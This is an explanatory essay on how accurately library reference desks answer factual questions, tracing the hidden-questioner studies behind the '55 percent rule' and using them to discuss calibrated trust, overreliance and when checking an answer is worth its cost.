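# How societies learn to calibrate trust in an information source that is often wrong

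## Reference desks, accuracy and trust that fits it

A reference desk is where library staff answer users' questions or direct them to sources. Public and academic libraries run such desks, and many also take questions by telephone, email and online chat. The service looks authoritative because a trained person with dictionaries, almanacs and databases answers questions that users could not answer alone. But when researchers began testing the desks in the late 1960s with factual questions whose answers they already knew, staff answered only about half of them correctly. The result was so regular that Peter Hernon and Charles McClure named it the 55 percent rule in 1986.

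The reference desk is a well-documented case of a general problem. People depend on many sources that are often wrong, from weather forecasts to AI systems, and seldom see their track records. They need some idea of how often a source errs to trust it the right amount, and they also need some way to tell which answers are wrong to use it well.

### What people ask at the desk

The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association (ALA), sets standards for reference work. RUSA's *Definitions of Reference* (2021) describes reference as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need". This includes showing a user how to search. It also includes referral, which means sending the user to another person, library or source instead of giving an answer. The definition excludes much of what desk staff do. ALA's *Reference Services*,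 a guide to keeping library statistics, classes questions about opening hours, printers and directions within the building separately as "directional" encounters, because staff can handle them without consulting any published source.

The remaining questions fall into a few kinds. A factual question has a specific answer, such as the population of Montana. Librarians call it a ready reference question if it is short and can be answered from one or two standard sources. A bibliographic question is about a particular publication, such as whether the library holds a certain book or what the numbers in a journal citation mean. A subject question is a request for material on a topic, such as articles on hospital infections for a nursing paper, and has no single correct answer. An instructional question is about how to use the library's tools. "I need help with my citations" is an example from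 a training page for desk staff at Lansing Community College (LCC).

How common each kind of question is depends on the library. Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, classified 256 questions from five academic libraries in Northern California. Of these, 11.3 percent were factual, 18.0 percent were bibliographic, and the other 70.7 percent were subject or instructional. Agosto and Anderton (2007), in *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, repeat a textbook's statement that ready reference questions are the majority at most public and academic desks. Whitlatch's count is the better evidence for academic libraries. The textbook may be closer to the truth for public libraries, since even in Whitlatch's academic sample, 11 of the 26 questions unrelated to course work or research were factual.

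Staff rarely answer from memory, or at least should not. The open textbook *Reference Librarianship* divides the "reference interview" into five steps: the user asks a question, the librarian clarifies what the user needs, they list likely sources together, they search, and the librarian asks whether the result is what the user was looking for. The last step checks whether the user is satisfied but not whether the answer is true, which a user who had to ask is poorly placed to judge.

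### Trust, reliance and credibility

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with equipment such as autopilots, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting what the source provides or acting on it. Beliefs about the source shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. People who trust a source usually rely on it, but a library user may trust the reference desk and still walk past because the queue is long. Another may have little trust in the librarian but act on the answer anyway, having nobody else to ask.

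A survey in which users say they trust the library is therefore weak evidence of what they do with its answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reaches a similar conclusion about AI advice. People can report high trust in a system that tends to agree with them, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad.

Credibility is different from accuracy. *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) treats it as how believable a source or message seems to the person receiving it, which depends mostly on how trustworthy and expert the source seems. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an answer is credible, whether or not it is correct. Readers of websites judge credibility from cues such as an author's credentials, a recent date, clear writing or a professional-looking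 page, and they check what they read only rarely or occasionally.

Cues can mislead in either direction. Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five ready reference questions, one per call. Staff answered correctly in 117 of the 125 calls, probably largely because the questions were easy. But they named no source in 86 calls and identified themselves as librarians or reference staff in only 31. One gave the correct name of the state's governor but sounded as if they were guessing. A caller who relied on these cues would have trusted the answers too little.

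### Knowing the average and spotting the errors

Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right. The desk is right about 55 times in 100, so a user who expects that rate has calibrated trust in it. Lee and See call it overtrust when a user expects more than the source can do, and distrust when a user expects less.

Discrimination is the ability to accept a source's right answers and reject its wrong ones. A person can have perfectly calibrated trust and no discrimination. In one of Agosto and Anderton's calls, a librarian was asked for the population of Montana and gave 281,421,906, the population of the whole United States. Anyone with a rough sense of the country would reject that answer. Another librarian was asked for the French word for "chiropractor", gave the word for "aromatherapy", and then asked the caller whether it sounded right. A caller who needed the translation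 could not have told, and knowing the desk's average accuracy would not have helped.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is something people do rather than a feeling they have, so even a user with calibrated trust overrelies whenever they accept a wrong answer.

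An example shows how much it helps to be able to tell a source's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a source is right 55 percent of the time and three people each ask it 1,000 questions, so each gets 550 right answers and 450 wrong ones.

| User | Accepted | Of these, right | Of these, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| Accepts half, at random | 500 | 275 | 225 | 55% |
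| Accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 630 | 495 | 135 | 79% |

The user who accepts half the answers at random has become more cautious after hearing about the 55 percent accuracy rate. This user rejects 275 right answers, and still only 55 percent of the accepted answers are right. The user who can partly tell right answers from wrong ones rejects only 55 right answers, and about 79 percent of the answers that user accepts are right.

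In general, let *p* be the source's accuracy, *h* the share of right answers that the user accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For a given source, the share of accepted answers that are right depends only on the ratio of *h* to *f*. A blanket warning that halved both rates, from 90 and 30 percent to 45 and 15, would leave that share at 79 percent, while the user would reject half of the right answers they had been accepting. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which deals with health information from AI systems, raises a similar concern that lowering people's trust may drive them to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions about when to rely on it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise argues that shifting users' average trust is not enough and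 that they need to recognise the situations in which a system is reliable. Telling right answers from wrong ones can compensate for a source's inaccuracy, but it is demanding. For 95 percent of the accepted answers from this source to be right, a user who still accepted 90 percent of the right ones would have to accept fewer than 6 percent of the wrong ones.

The rates of 90 and 30 percent also don't distinguish between users who accept a right answer after weighing it and users who accept it merely because it matches what they already thought. Experimenters can separate the two cases by asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used measures that isolate cases where the person and the AI disagreed, and ten used the older method of counting how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

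Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, devised a way to measure the distinction. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare three scores. *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always picks the better of the two recommendations, as far as the information allows. *R*ᵐ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but chooses the best occasions for it. *B* is the real person's score. The gap *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

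Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original experimenters had suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main calculation overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do, because it in effect lets that decision-maker see the outcomes in the data, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusion. Unlike these participants, most library users come to the desk with no answer of their own to compare with the librarian's.

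### When a check is worth its cost

Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can still look the answer up elsewhere. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on three quantities: the accuracy *p*, the loss *L* from acting on a wrong answer, and the cost *c* of a check. Without a check the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the user should check when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *L* shows that the user should check when the probability of a wrong answer, 1 − *p*, exceeds *c*/*L*. Suppose *L* = 20 and *c* = 5, both in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. The threshold is then 0.25, so the user should check a source that is right less than 75 percent of the time. If the source is right 55 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.45 × 20 = 9, which is more than the 5 minutes a check takes. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the expected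 loss is only 0.05 × 20 = 1, and checking wastes effort.

Here, calibrated trust helps even without discrimination. Over 1,000 questions, a user who wrongly believes that the 55 percent source is right 95 percent of the time will check nothing and lose 450 × 20 = 9,000. A user who knows the true figure will check everything, which costs 5,000. The user from the last row of the table can do slightly better by checking only the 370 answers that look doubtful. Those checks cost 1,850 and the 135 errors the user misses cost 2,700, for a total of 4,550. With these numbers, most of the saving comes from knowing the average. That could change if checks cost more or discrimination were sharper.

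The rule assumes that a check always finds the error in time to prevent the loss, but real checks sometimes fail. If a check catches only a share *d* of the errors, the left side of the rule becomes *d* × (1 − *p*) × *L*, and for the 55 percent source, a check that catches fewer than about 56 percent of errors is no longer worth making. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the catch rate depend on effort. In its illustrative formula, with the other parameter set to 1, a check finds two-thirds of the errors with one unit of effort and eight-ninths with four, but never all of them. A second reference book that copied its figure from the first would be a poor check, however easy it was to consult, because it would repeat any error in that figure.

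### Who is in a position to learn

All of this assumes that somebody knows *p*, which is hard for an individual user to find out. The user needs ground-truth feedback, which means learning whether an answer was correct after relying on it. Even with feedback on every answer, most people ask the desk too few questions to estimate *p* precisely. With ten answers, an estimate of 55 percent has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way at the 95 percent confidence level. Few users can judge an answer by its content, either. In Whitlatch's survey, users reported good knowledge of the subject in only 17.3 percent of transactions.

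The profession that runs the desks sees far more questions. Its members can compare notes, notice which kinds go wrong, and change how they train new staff. But librarians know sources better than they know subjects. The librarians in Whitlatch's survey said they had good subject knowledge in 51.8 percent of transactions. She cites the library scholar Patrick Wilson's argument that librarians must mostly take the content of reference works as given. They also don't see what happens to an answer after the user leaves. In the same survey, users who told staff how well the answer had met their need were more likely to have found what they wanted, though this correlation can't show which came first.

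Public institutions such as universities and state library agencies can put a large number of questions to many libraries and score the replies, which neither users nor desk staff can easily do. A thousand scored answers narrow the margin of error to about 3 percentage points. Routine government statistics are no substitute. The federal Public Libraries Survey, in a definition that the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) passes on to its libraries, counts consultations in which staff "recommend, interpret, evaluate, and/or use information resources" to help someone, whether or not the answer is right. To measure a desk's accuracy, somebody has to ask its staff questions with known answers, preferably without warning, because staff who expect a test might take more care than usual.

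## Testing librarians with disguised questioners, 1967–1986

Until the late 1960s hardly anyone used disguised questioners to check a reference desk's answers. In 1964 Rothstein's *The Measurement and Evaluation of Reference Service* reviewed two generations of attempts to measure reference work and found that the most common method was counting questions. He thought that a count probably missed at least 40 percent of them. Counting also gave pointing someone to the card catalogue the same weight as compiling a long bibliography. Some libraries recorded how many minutes each question took, which was easy to do consistently, but more time didn't necessarily mean a better answer.

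The figures on success came from library staff or users, and were so high that Rothstein said they "could hardly be bettered by paying for testimonials". Librarians at the Los Angeles Public Library reported answering 99.71 percent of questions satisfactorily. In a group of 13 libraries, staff reported success rates of 96 percent for public libraries, 91 percent for college libraries and 88 percent for special libraries, which serve a company or a profession. At the University of Michigan, 54 percent of users surveyed rated the reference service excellent, 37 percent good and 1 percent poor.

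These numbers measure what librarians and users believed about the answers. A librarian who gives a wrong figure in good faith will log a success, and the user may go away pleased. Murfin and Gugelchuk, in *Development and Testing of a Reference Transaction Assessment Instrument*, criticised earlier surveys for asking one broad question about satisfaction without tying it to the information the user received, so a courteous librarian could earn a high rating with a poor answer. Rothstein had proposed a more demanding method, giving library users and reference librarians the same questions and comparing their speed and accuracy, but the librarians would have known they were being tested.

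### Why the questioners hid their purpose

Terence Crowley made the first hidden test of reference service in 1967, for his doctoral dissertation, and Thomas Childers soon followed with another. Childers (1972) observed in *Managing the Quality of Reference/Information Service* that few earlier measures had dealt with what the user received. Childers (1991) recalls in *Scouting the perimeters of unobtrusive study of reference* that Crowley wanted to know whether librarians were giving out correct information on current events. Crowley drew on *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), a book by Eugene Webb and colleagues about studying people's behaviour without their noticing. Investigators outside libraries used similar methods to check tax officials' advice and the information police gave by telephone.

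Researchers call this kind of hidden test "unobtrusive" and call the questioner, who is trained to pose as an ordinary user, a "proxy". If staff knew about the test and took extra care, their score would overstate how well they usually serve the public.

Researchers took this for granted for some 15 years, until Weech and Goldhor (1982) tested it in *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*. They used 30 questions to compare how staff performed when they knew about the evaluation and when they did not. Staff answered a larger share correctly when they knew, a difference statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Childers describes the difference as real but not large, and in 1991 he knew of no other direct comparison. The study covered only five libraries, which he counts among the best in Illinois, so the effect of a warning on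 weaker libraries remained unknown.

*Success in answering reference questions* (1987), however, reports two studies in which librarians knew they were being tested and still scored in the same range as librarians in hidden tests, around 55 percent. These studies are weaker evidence about the effect of a warning, because their scores are compared with results from other researchers' questions at other libraries, whereas Weech and Goldhor used the same questions in both hidden and announced tests. They do suggest that the low scores in hidden tests were not due only to catching staff off guard.

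### How a test worked

Researchers first chose questions, favouring those with short, factual and unambiguous answers. Every proxy could ask such a question in roughly the same words, and the librarian had little reason to ask what the caller meant. Researchers often made sure the library owned a source containing the answer, so that a failure would reflect how staff used the collection rather than gaps in it. Marcia Myers and Jassim Jirjees, who extended the method to academic libraries, also had practising librarians confirm that the questions resembled real ones. Critics later disputed whether such questions could represent reference work as a whole.

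Next the researchers decided what would count as a correct answer. Childers illustrates the difficulty with the post office abbreviation for Alaska. A strict scorer might require the librarian to say that both letters are capitals, with no space and no punctuation, while a lenient one would accept "a, k". He recommends leniency because the test concerns people's performance at their jobs, but admits that a real user might see the answer differently. Where researchers followed that advice, their scores would, if anything, have overstated the reference desk's accuracy.

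The proxies were usually students. In a later study at Illinois State University, for example, the researchers recruited 20 undergraduates and trained them by explaining the study at a group session, rehearsing how to pose the questions and then briefing each student individually. They asked the students to keep the project secret. They also withheld the answers, so a student could not give the librarian a hint or react suspiciously to a mistake.

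Most early proxies asked by telephone. Telephone tests are easy to standardise, but the researcher learns only the librarian's final answer. A proxy who visits the library can also note which books the librarian opened, how long the search took and whether the librarian sent the user elsewhere. Visits also have problems. In *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, Tewell (2010) points out that the proxies in Hernon and McClure's 1986 test approached whoever they presumed to be the reference librarian, who might have been support staff. No second observer confirmed what the proxies wrote down.

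Finally, the researchers scored the replies. The usual measure was the correct answer fill rate, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions asked. They first had to decide how to treat a referral, a partial answer or an abstention, in which the librarian declines to answer or says "I don't know". These decisions can change the rate substantially. Childers puts most studies at 50 to 60 percent, but says the rate may reach 75 percent when referrals to outside sources count as correct. In 1978 he tried scoring referrals more strictly, by putting the original question to the outside source the library had recommended and scoring the library on that source's reply.

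The Illinois State researchers used a 15-point scale, with 15 for a complete and correct answer, 10 for a referral to a person or source that would supply one, 5 for no answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Almost a third of 190 responses earned the full 15 points, and about 58 percent earned at least 10. A library could therefore report a success rate of about one-third if it thought its job was to give students answers, or about 58 percent if it thought its job was to lead students to them.

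Some librarians objected that the procedure invaded staff privacy and took up working time with invented questions. By 1991, Childers thought these complaints had become less frequent, partly because people accepted that a paid professional serving the public gives up some privacy at work. Tewell still regards the lack of informed consent as a serious difficulty that can make it harder to get an ethics board to approve a study.

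### From public to academic libraries

Crowley and Childers published their two studies together in 1971 as *Information Service in Public Libraries*. In both, anonymous callers asked public libraries standard questions. Crowley and Childers also gathered figures on each library's spending per head on books and staff to see how funding related to correct answers.

An early reviewer of the book gives success rates of 36 percent for Crowley and 54 percent for Childers. Only Childers's figure fits later accounts. Tewell gives a range of 50 to 62 percent for the research behind the 55 percent rule, and other summaries give roughly 50 to 60 percent for the 1971 book as a whole. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is Crowley's questions about current events, which the reviewer also blamed for his low figure. A printed almanac can name an official who has since left office, so even a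 skilled librarian who trusts it will give a wrong answer. Later writers may have left these questions out or scored them differently. Childers's 54 percent is therefore the safer figure to quote.

Crowley's result suggests that library staff were less reliable on facts that had changed recently. Users can often recognise a question about such facts without knowing the answer, so the result still helps them decide when to trust the desk in a way that an overall success rate does not.

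Childers saw the method as a form of quality control. In his 1972 article he proposed that libraries use it to monitor their own service and that the profession use it to set national standards. Libraries do not seem to have adopted the method right away.

Myers and Jirjees published the first two such studies of academic libraries in 1983. Myers had callers telephone 40 libraries at two-year colleges, universities and other institutions in the southeastern United States, and the callers received correct answers to 50 percent of their questions. Jirjees tested the libraries of five state colleges in the Northeast, which answered 56.6 percent correctly. Poor results were therefore not confined to public libraries. The difference between the two figures means little, since the libraries differed and Jirjees tested only five.

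The researchers also examined whether a library's accuracy was related to characteristics such as its budget, collection size and number of reference librarians. Larger libraries and those with longer opening hours gave more correct answers, but most other characteristics had little or no relation to accuracy. A caller could have used a library's size as a rough guide to its accuracy, but not to tell whether a particular answer was wrong. Jirjees also found that only 56 percent of staff told the caller where the information came from, so many callers had no source to check.

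### Hernon and McClure's test of 1986

Hernon and McClure tested 26 libraries in the federal depository program, through which the US Government Printing Office supplies government publications to about 1,400 libraries. The 26 were in the West, South and Midwest, with one public and one academic library in each city, and all held the publications needed to answer the test questions. Tewell notes that questions about government documents are more likely than ordinary reference questions to need specialist knowledge, although staff could have found every source through their own library's catalogue.

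The researchers wrote 15 factual and bibliographic questions. Library science students from the University of Arizona and the University of Oklahoma put some of the questions to general reference librarians and the rest to government documents librarians. Over four months, the students asked all 15 questions at each of 26 libraries, for a total of 390 tests.

Staff answered 241 correctly, or 62 percent. The rate was 59 percent for general reference librarians and 65 percent for documents librarians. This gap is weak evidence that the documents specialists were more accurate. Each group was asked questions roughly 200 times, so the margin of error on the difference is close to 10 percentage points, and the two groups answered different questions.

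Whitlatch gives the counts behind the failures, which make it possible to set out all 390 results:

| What the librarian did | Askings | Share of all askings |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer | 241 | 61.8% |
| Gave wrong data | 96 | 24.6% |
| Said "don't know" and made no referral | 30 | 7.7% |
| Wrongly said that the library had no source | 23 | 5.9% |

Librarians gave wrong data in 64 percent of the 149 failures, said they didn't know in 20 percent, and mistakenly said the library had no source in 15 percent. A user who receives wrong data has no warning that it is wrong, while one who hears "don't know" can try elsewhere. A user who hears that the library has no source may give up too early, but does not leave with a false answer.

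Librarians gave 337 answers, and 241 of them, or 72 percent, were correct. A user with calibrated trust would expect the desk to solve the problem 62 percent of the time, which is the fill rate, but after receiving an answer would give it a 72 percent chance of being correct.

The more often staff abstain, the further a desk's fill rate (the share of questions it answers correctly) falls below the share of its answers that are correct. The studies disagree about how often staff abstained. Childers, summarising two decades of tests, says that relatively few answers were wrong and that the main failure was turning the question away. Hernon and McClure found nearly twice as many wrong answers as non-answers. Suppose two desks each answer 55 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 10 wrong answers and abstains 35 times, so about 85 percent of its answers are right. The second never abstains,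 so only 55 percent of its answers are right. Users have much more reason to check the second desk's answers, even though both desks have the same fill rate.

Librarians offered a referral in only 17 percent of interactions, or about 66 times. General reference staff could have passed difficult questions to the documents specialists, but the proxies did not say that they were asking for government documents. Tewell suggests that the specialists were better able to recognise such questions. General staff who did not recognise one would not have thought to refer it.

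Hernon and McClure also timed the staff, from the moment the proxy asked the question until the librarian gave a result. The average was three to five minutes whichever question the proxy asked, and it varied little between public and academic libraries or between the two groups of librarians. Two-thirds of the correct answers came within three minutes and 89 percent within five. Librarians seldom searched for longer than that, so there is little evidence on whether longer searches would have helped.

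### How 62 percent became 55

Hernon and McClure generalised from this test and earlier ones that librarians spend no more than five minutes on most factual and bibliographic questions. They called this the five-minute answer rule. They also concluded that reference librarians answer about 55 percent of such questions correctly.

Hernon and McClure's own result, 62 percent, was well above 55. If the 390 askings are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the plausible range is 57 to 67 percent, which excludes 55. The true uncertainty is larger, because the askings repeated only 15 questions and another 15 might have proved harder or easier. But the 55 percent rule summarised a body of studies, including some of their own, whose results Tewell puts between 50 and 62 percent. Childers's 54 percent, Myers's 50, Jirjees's 56.6 and the new 62 have a simple average of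 just under 56. The studies differed too much in their questions and libraries for an average to be precise, so the rule is best read as a round number for the middle of their results.

In 1991 Childers reviewed more than sixty studies and still placed most results between 50 and 60 percent. He also reported that individual libraries and librarians scored as high as 100 percent, so the average could be a poor guide to the accuracy of a particular reference desk.

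Some of that variation was luck. In Hernon and McClure's test, each group of librarians faced only seven or eight questions per library. A desk with a true accuracy of 55 percent has about a 15 percent chance of getting two or fewer of seven questions right and about a 10 percent chance of getting at least six right. A test of this size can estimate the average for a group of libraries, but reliably separating a good desk from a bad one would have taken many more questions per library.

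Hernon and McClure asked the profession whether a service that answered no more than about 60 percent of factual questions correctly should keep its central place in the library, along with its staff and money. They did not propose that users adjust their trust to the new figure. Myers, who had found 50 percent accuracy, had similarly argued that academic libraries should put more weight on guidance and teaching, which she hoped they did better. Hernon and McClure also offered an alternative, which was for libraries to put more effort into accuracy, as Maryland was already doing by retraining its librarians. They wanted libraries to assess their answers as part of deciding whether to give the service a less central place or improve it.

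## What the 55 percent figure did and did not measure

Critics of Hernon and McClure, who had questioned the future of the service, disputed the figure itself. A score in a hidden test depends on how well librarians do their work, which questions the researchers choose, and what they count as a right answer. People who take 55 percent as the chance of a right answer at the desk are making the doubtful assumption that their own question resembles the researchers' questions. It is also doubtful that every failure in the tests was a wrong answer, as one must assume to conclude that the other 45 percent of answers are wrong.

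### How choosing the questions pulls scores towards the middle

In *The Design and Interpretation of Unobtrusive Evaluations* (2005), Hubbertz argued that the 55 percent rule was largely a product of how researchers picked their questions. They commonly dropped questions that almost every library or almost no library answered correctly, so the average for the remaining questions had to fall somewhere in between.

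Dropping such questions makes sense if the aim is to compare libraries. A question that every library answers correctly cannot distinguish good libraries from bad ones. If 95 percent answer it correctly, two libraries picked at random will get different results less than 10 percent of the time. If 50 percent do, the two will differ half the time, so questions of middling difficulty distinguish libraries best.

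Leaving out very easy and very hard questions can change the average a great deal. If librarians answer ten candidate questions correctly 20, 45, 55, 65, 95, 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100 percent of the time, the mean is 77.5 percent. A researcher who drops every question below 25 percent or above 90 percent keeps only those at 45, 55 and 65, which lowers the mean to 55 percent even though the librarians are just as competent.

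Hubbertz accepted that mid-range scores could help to compare libraries, or different ways of running a service within one library, if all were tested with the same questions. He thought such scores useless for judging the overall quality of reference work. Many published studies did not even use a uniform test. *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a post on a Princeton librarian's blog, quotes Hubbertz as calling their inconsistent results "for practical purposes, nearly worthless".

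His argument explains why scores near 100 percent were rare, but not why so many fell between 50 and 60. With cut-offs at 25 and 90 percent, the average could be anywhere between them. If the three surviving questions in the example had scored 30, 35 and 40 percent, the result would have been a 35 percent rule. The clustering around 55 must come partly from something else, such as researchers borrowing each other's questions or librarians being about equally good at questions of this kind.

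Not every researcher filtered questions by their success rate. *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, by Elzy, Nourie and colleagues, describes a test at Illinois State University that started with hundreds of candidate questions. The researchers discarded those the library's collection could not answer and those of a kind its users seldom asked. The 58 questions they kept varied widely in difficulty. One earned the full 15 points all six times students asked it, while another averaged 2.3 points over the three times it was asked.

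Many researchers discarded questions that the collection could not answer, which pushes scores up because real users also ask such questions and leave without an answer, however skilled the librarian is. The researchers' choices therefore biased the figure in both directions, and nobody can tell from the published averages which effect was larger.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The results of tests with unusually easy or hard questions fit Hubbertz's argument. Partin tested telephone reference at rural public libraries with easy questions, such as what a nautical mile is and what the address of the *Wall Street Journal* is. Staff answered 81 percent correctly. Dilevko and Dolan called 21 Canadian public libraries about topics then in the newspapers, such as whether it was legal to sell a manganese-based petrol additive in Canada and whether any publication listed the abandoned communities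 of Newfoundland. Only 34.2 percent of the replies were correct, even with credit for referrals that led to a right answer. Agosto and Anderton, who compare the two results, asked their own easy questions and found that 93.6 percent of the answers were correct.

The two studies tested different libraries, so the 47-point gap between Partin's result and Dilevko and Dolan's may not be due to question difficulty alone. But Partin's libraries were rural, and rural libraries tend to be small. Larger libraries had given more correct answers in earlier tests, so differences between the libraries are unlikely to explain much of Partin's higher score.

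It is less clear whether the usual test questions were easier or harder than a librarian's ordinary work. Hernon and McClure considered them easier than average. If they were right, staff would presumably do worse on the rest of their work, and the 55 percent rule would overstate their overall accuracy.

Whitlatch had evidence against the idea that factual questions are the easy part of the job. She asked the librarians in her five academic libraries to rate each real question on five measures of how unfamiliar the task was. Factual questions were rated more unfamiliar than the rest on three of them. They required sources that the librarians used less often, were less like other questions, and covered less familiar subjects. The differences were modest. She suggests that library catalogues are part of the reason, because they direct people to books on a broad topic and rarely to the page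 with a particular fact.

Users' reports in the same survey suggest that factual questions tended to end in complete success or complete failure. Users found everything they needed for 78.6 percent of factual questions and 62.6 percent of subject and instructional ones. They found nothing for 10.7 percent of factual questions and 4.1 percent of the others. A librarian who searches for articles on hospital infections will usually find something useful, but a search for the population of Montana either produces the number or does not. The comparison included only 28 factual questions, so the 10.7 percent is three people and the pattern is suggestive at best.

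Elzy and colleagues also expected ready reference questions to produce better scores than questions that needed more research. They sorted their 58 questions by the number of sources required and by how difficult they judged each one to be. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some questions were clearly much harder than others, but even experienced librarians were not good at predicting which. A user would probably find it no easier to judge whether the desk could handle a question.

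### How much of the work the tests covered

In a 1987 rebuttal to Hernon and McClure, Childers objected that researchers had tested one kind of service and drawn conclusions about all of them. He estimated that short, factual, unambiguous questions made up about one-eighth of the demands on a public library's reference desk. The rest included requests for advice on what to read, help with search strategy, long bibliographies and lessons in using the library. Most of the early tests used the telephone, although in many libraries telephone calls made up much less than half of reference questions.

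The one-eighth estimate is rough, and two counts that Childers himself cites are about four times as high. In one public library, Diane Brown found that short-answer questions made up 54 percent of telephone questions. Caroline Heiber found that they made up 48 percent of questions asked in person. Part of the difference may come from what each of them counted as a reference demand. For public libraries, the two counts are better evidence than the estimate.

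The critics had a stronger case in academic libraries. Only 11.3 percent of the questions in Whitlatch's sample were factual. The tests also used bibliographic questions, and the two types together made up 29.3 percent of her sample. Of the 237 questions for which she knew both the type and the purpose, 17, or 7.2 percent, were factual questions connected with course work or research.

Factual and bibliographic questions make up only 29.3 percent of the total, so a test score on them is a limited measure of the service as a whole. If staff succeed on 55 percent of them, that contributes about 16 percentage points to the overall success rate. The other 70.7 percent of questions could add anything from nothing to nearly 71 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 87 percent. Success on one kind of question might predict success on another, but Whitlatch knew of no research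 that had established such a link.

Hernon and McClure replied to Whitlatch and other critics in 1989. They said it was obvious that factual and bibliographic questions did not represent everything users ask, and that hidden tests examined only particular aspects of the service. They also complained that Whitlatch had given no information about the reliability of her own data, and pointed out that researchers using other methods had obtained results that supported theirs.

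In their reply, Hernon and McClure concede that the rule applies to only part of the work. Agreement between methods is a better defence, but its strength depends on the methods used. If librarians know they are being tested but researchers still choose the questions, that choice can produce the same middling score. Murfin and Gugelchuk, whom Hernon and McClure also cited, had asked users and librarians about real questions, so the selection of test questions cannot explain their results. However, a user's report of success does not show that the answer was correct.

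### What happened with real users' questions

Matthew Saxton and John Richardson used real reference questions instead of invented ones, collected over three weeks at 13 public libraries in Southern California. In 2002 they reported that librarians had answered over 90 percent of a random sample of these questions accurately. Richardson argued the same year that reference service was better than the profession had thought.

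*Peer review of chat reference transcripts* (Pomerantz, Luo and McClure, 2006) rejects a looser definition of accuracy as the explanation for Saxton and Richardson's high figure. It reports that both Saxton and Richardson and Hernon and McClure required an answer to be complete and correct, and did not count referrals. McClure, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, is also the McClure of the 55 percent rule, so he had no obvious motive to make the newer result look more comparable than it was.

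A random sample includes easy questions as often as people ask them. Even an unfiltered list of test questions does not match that frequency, because researchers usually ask every library each question the same number of times. In the ten-question example above, the six easiest questions have an average success rate of about 98 percent and the four hardest about 46 percent. If the easy ones made up 80 percent of what users asked, the desk would succeed about 88 percent of the time. The score would still be 77.5 percent on the unfiltered test and 55 percent on the filtered one. Saxton and Richardson's result is therefore compatible with the older scores, even if librarians had not improved in the years between.

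Real questions are harder to score because somebody has to decide afterwards what the right answer was. Childers had helped run a California study in which a national panel of reference experts judged the replies to a random sample of real questions. He thought the method's main advantage was that it covered the full range of questions. Its drawbacks were that a panel was hard to assemble and that experts were likely to disagree, especially about ambiguous questions. Expert judges might also share a librarian's mistaken confidence in a reference book.

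A figure based on real questions is still more relevant to someone deciding how much to trust a public library's reference desk with an ordinary question. But common, easy questions dominate that figure, so a user with an unusual question who expected 90 percent accuracy could be badly disappointed.

### Wrong answers, referrals and abstentions

Even where the test questions were suitable, a fill rate counts wrong answers, referrals and abstentions all as failures, although only wrong answers leave the user with a false belief. A referral takes extra time but may lead to the answer.

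Paskoff telephoned 51 academic health and hospital libraries with six factual questions. Staff answered 63.4 percent of the questions correctly, referred the caller elsewhere for 25.2 percent and gave no answer to 7.8 percent. They answered only 3.6 percent wrongly, or about 11 out of 306. Health librarians may be unusually willing to refer a question because a mistake could harm a patient.

Hernon and McClure's librarians had a fill rate of 62 percent, almost the same as in Paskoff's test, but wrong data made up 64 percent of their failures. In Paskoff's test, wrong answers made up about 10 percent of the failures and referrals nearly 70 percent.

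A 1983 survey of Maryland public libraries came closer to Paskoff's result. Callers and visitors put the same 40 questions to 60 library outlets, for 2,400 inquiries in all. Dudak's *The Myth of Half Right Reference* reprints the full breakdown. Staff answered correctly 54.9 percent of the time, which matches the 55 percent rule, but incorrectly only 5.7 percent of the time. The table below compares the three tests. Its fourth column counts only right and wrong answers, and the last subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones.

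| Test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paskoff, health libraries | 63.4% | 3.6% | 95% | 59.8 |
| Maryland, public libraries | 54.9% | 5.7% | 91% | 49.2 |
| Hernon and McClure, government documents | 61.8% | 24.6% | 72% | 37.2 |

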